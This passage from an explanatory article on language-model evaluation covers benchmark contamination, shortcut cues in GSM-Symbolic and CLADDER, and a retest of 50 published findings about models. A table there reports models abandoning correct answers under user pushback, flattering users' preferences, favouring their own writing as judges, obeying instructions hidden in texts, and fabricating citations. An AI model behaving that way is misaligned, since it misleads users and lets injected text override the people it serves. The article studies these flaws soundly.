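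Rankings are most likely to be stable when the models differ widely in ability. Such stability does not establish which of two models with similar scores is better, and Sclar and colleagues could reverse the order of such models by changing the prompt's layout. Rewording a question also leaves many cues in place, such as hints in the answer options, so two versions of a benchmark can agree because they contain the same shortcut.

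### Memorised questions and surface cues

The scores may have fallen on the reworded questions because the new wordings were harder, or because the models' training data included the original questions, which is called *contamination*. A contaminated model may recall an answer and then fail when the wording changes. A model that relies on a surface cue will also fail if the new wording removes the cue, so a drop alone doesn't show the cause.

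We can use the toy film reviews to separate the two. Suppose three models correctly classify every positive review that ends in "!".

| How the model answers | Original review | New positive review ending in "!" | Original review without "!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the verdict | Right | Right | Right |
| Follows the mark | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Recalls the test set | Right | Guesses | Wrong if the edit prevents recall |

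A model that memorised the test set will score worse on new reviews that keep the cue, but a model that relies on the cue will not. Both may score worse on old reviews with the cue removed, so that test can't distinguish them. An evaluator therefore needs new test examples both with and without the cue.

Evaluators can't rely on software to find contamination beforehand. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) cite a 2025 comparison in which detection methods rarely agreed.

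Their own experiment shows that a model can score high on unseen questions without doing the intended task. They trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for the "url" when the database calls that column "website", so the model is supposed to look up the name in a description of the database. Only one copy had the description during training, but the other still got 93.5% of table and column names right on new test questions. The model's earlier training consisted only of short stories, so it could not have seen the test before. The copy without the description presumably learned which synonyms go together in this dataset.

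Habibi and colleagues propose looking inside the model for evidence that it uses the description. They check whether changing a name in the description changes the model's preferred answer, whether a single layer carries that effect, and whether the same layer does so across examples. The copy trained with the description passed on 76 of 100 prompts, and the copy trained without it passed on 59. That gap is small for a test of whether the mechanism exists. Deleting the description at test time gives a clearer result, because the copy trained with it then gets no queries fully correct, down from 94.0%.

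### Generated maths problems

A program can generate as many new questions from templates as an evaluator needs, and a model is unlikely to have memorised them. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals.

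The researchers also added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, much as Shi and colleagues had done in 2023. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and the added clause mentions that five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Across models, accuracy fell by up to 65%.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that many of the smaller drops, those from new names and numbers alone, could be chance. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, the usual formula gives a standard error of

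√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points

A drop of 5 points from the original set is then only 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require.

That formula assumes a fresh draw of questions, however, whereas *GSM-Symbolic* keeps the same 100 templates and changes their details. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the templates and solves the other 20 half the time. Its average is still 90%, but only the 20 uncertain templates add noise, and the standard error is

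√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The same drop is now 2.2 standard errors and would count as significant. For a real model, whether the drop is significant depends on how the model's errors are spread across the templates. Testing repeated versions of each template can show this spread.

Most models scored lower on the new versions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have easier numbers than the templates produce, every model would do worse on the new versions without having memorised anything. The largest drops from the irrelevant clause are far too big for either objection to explain.

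Newer models seem more robust on school maths, judging by GPT-5's results in FLUKE. This is only indirect evidence about how they handle the irrelevant clause, because FLUKE's edits are different.

### Generated questions with their own shortcuts

New questions from an old template still contain the template's patterns. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables affect which (the causal graph), gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an action will make an outcome more likely. Jin and colleagues released CLADDER in 2023, and more than 20 later evaluations used its data.

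Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and looked for ways to answer them without causal reasoning. Many of the questions about the effect of an action can be answered correctly almost every time by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, even when a question supplies as many as seven probabilities. This comparison is the correct method when nothing influences both the action and the outcome, but it is a shortcut when such a common cause exists and the comparison happens to give the right answer anyway.

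The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It averaged 87% across the ten question types and scored 100% on one of them. An earlier study by Pacchiardi and colleagues had ranked CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts, so a benchmark that does well in one search for shortcuts can still contain others.

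Language models also learned the patterns quickly. Four open models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After training on 2,000 of its questions, they all exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they all exceeded 94%. The models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns.

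#### Removing information from the questions

If a model reasons from the causal graph, deleting the graph should make it fail. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the graph, the background conditions, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A model might recover part of the graph from the remaining probabilities, which include the variables' names, but the small drop is hard to reconcile with careful use of the graph.

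They also deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed between 61% and 71%. That expectation was too strict for the versions missing only one probability. Suppose the answer depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one can guess that it is the larger whenever it is above 0.5, and will be right 75% of the time. Such guessing can't explain the scores with every probability deleted, which must come from the wording or from everyday knowledge about the variables.

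Very small deletions sometimes had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any of several minor words raised that to almost 100%.

#### Exposure to the test

Newer models do better on CLADDER, and recent reasoning models regularly score over 90%. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the models were trained on CLADDER data and learned its patterns. Many public repositories contain copies of the data, and another group reported that o4-mini had produced text in CLADDER's style without being asked to.

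A further check used CounterBench, a separate benchmark of similar questions with abstract variable names. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, 29 to 44 points below their CLADDER results. The two benchmarks have the same design and nominally test the same skill, but their results support opposite conclusions.

The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which complicates the explanation. The two benchmarks must share some surface patterns, and if the leading models had relied on those, they should have done well on both. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the models seem to use something else. Scores so close to 50% on yes-or-no questions could also mean that a model gave nearly the same answer every time, or interpreted the questions in a way that didn't match the answer key. These results show that a high CLADDER score is not enough to establish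 causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of what the models do instead.

For future tests, they suggest keeping the generator and its questions private, or at least comparing every language model with a simple model trained on the public data. This comparison serves the same purpose for generated questions as the hypothesis-only baseline does for SNLI.

### Fifty published findings, tested again

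A result can also go out of date because the models have changed. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They used the same setup for every model and fitted a trend to show how each effect changed with release date. The relative effect is

e = effect on the fitted trend in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

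A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as when researchers first reported it. A claim has *expired* if e is 0.2 or less. For example, if a paper found that an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 30 points, the claim would expire once the trend fell to 6 points. The effect could still be strong in individual models, since one model in five might lose 30 points while the others lost none.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
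|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the claims had failed or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, gives their average lifespan as about 16 months. A tendency to overcomplicate simple maths problems faded about six weeks after the finding was published, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

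Several of the claims concern cues and preferences like those in robustness tests:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long text | Expired |
| Models abandon a right answer when the user challenges it | Expired |
| Models prefer abstracts written by AI | Expired, with a reversed trend |
| Model judges prefer longer answers | Weakened |
| Models obey instructions hidden in a text they are reading | Weakened |
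| Model judges prefer their own writing | Strengthened |
| Models' praise follows the user's preference | Strengthened |

Preferences seem to last longer than failures of ability, though only three of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened. The result for length fits Soumik's tests, in which some judges still rewarded padding. Soumik also found almost no bias towards an answer because of its position, with scores of 0.04 or less for every judge, well below the bias towards Markdown. A developer who corrects only for the order of the answers would therefore miss the larger bias towards Markdown.

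Queen and Zou chose 50 widely cited claims about language models rather than a random sample, and developers have the most reason to fix failures that many people know about. Researchers also tend to publish striking effects, which often look smaller on a second test even if nothing has changed. Queen and Zou's reproduction checks can reveal this if the original model is still available. Their study appeared online in November 2026 without peer review.

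Other retests show slower change. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers tasks where the user spreads the information over several messages. The performance loss shrank only from 39% to 33% in the newer models, so about 85% of the original effect remains.

### Whether an expired finding means the reliance is gone

Models might pass an old test because they no longer rely on the cue, or because developers have trained them on that test or close copies of it. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies focus on models that respond to observed problems. Queen and Zou repeated the original setups, which makes the old and new results comparable but also means that developers could have known many of the tests for years.

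Recent models score over 90% on CLADDER, so a claim that language models do little better than chance on its questions would now be out of date. But the deletion tests and CounterBench give good reason to doubt that these models have learned to reason about causes in general.

A narrow test can also stop exposing failures while a related weakness remains. GPT-4, for example, passed the word-overlap part of HANS but still made many errors when researchers added an irrelevant phrase containing "not". Models can now find facts in the middle of a long text, but long stretches of random letters still made GPT-5.4 less reliable in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

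Some expired claims probably reflect a real improvement. Letter counting is one example, because an evaluator can make up new words, and a model that counts their letters correctly has the ability, however it got it. Six weeks is little time to build and release a new model, so in the six-week case, general progress or a fix already under way seems more likely than training against the published test.

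To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator can repeat the old test with new questions and then change the cue. If a model once favoured long answers, she could test padding, repetition and unnecessary detail separately. She should also look for the opposite preference, which Fein and colleagues found in reward models after developers corrected for length. The reversed trend for AI-written abstracts could be a similar overcorrection.

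She may need to check the answer key too. Jiang, Chang and Xu's *When Benchmarks Age* gives the example of a question about the world's most populous country. The benchmark's answer is China, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

A finding that no longer holds for new models can still apply to older ones that people use. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the retests, points to a paper from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Those conclusions may be wrong about current models, but they are useful to anyone who still uses GPT-4o. For example, recent models rarely fabricate citations, but Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, says that fake references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.
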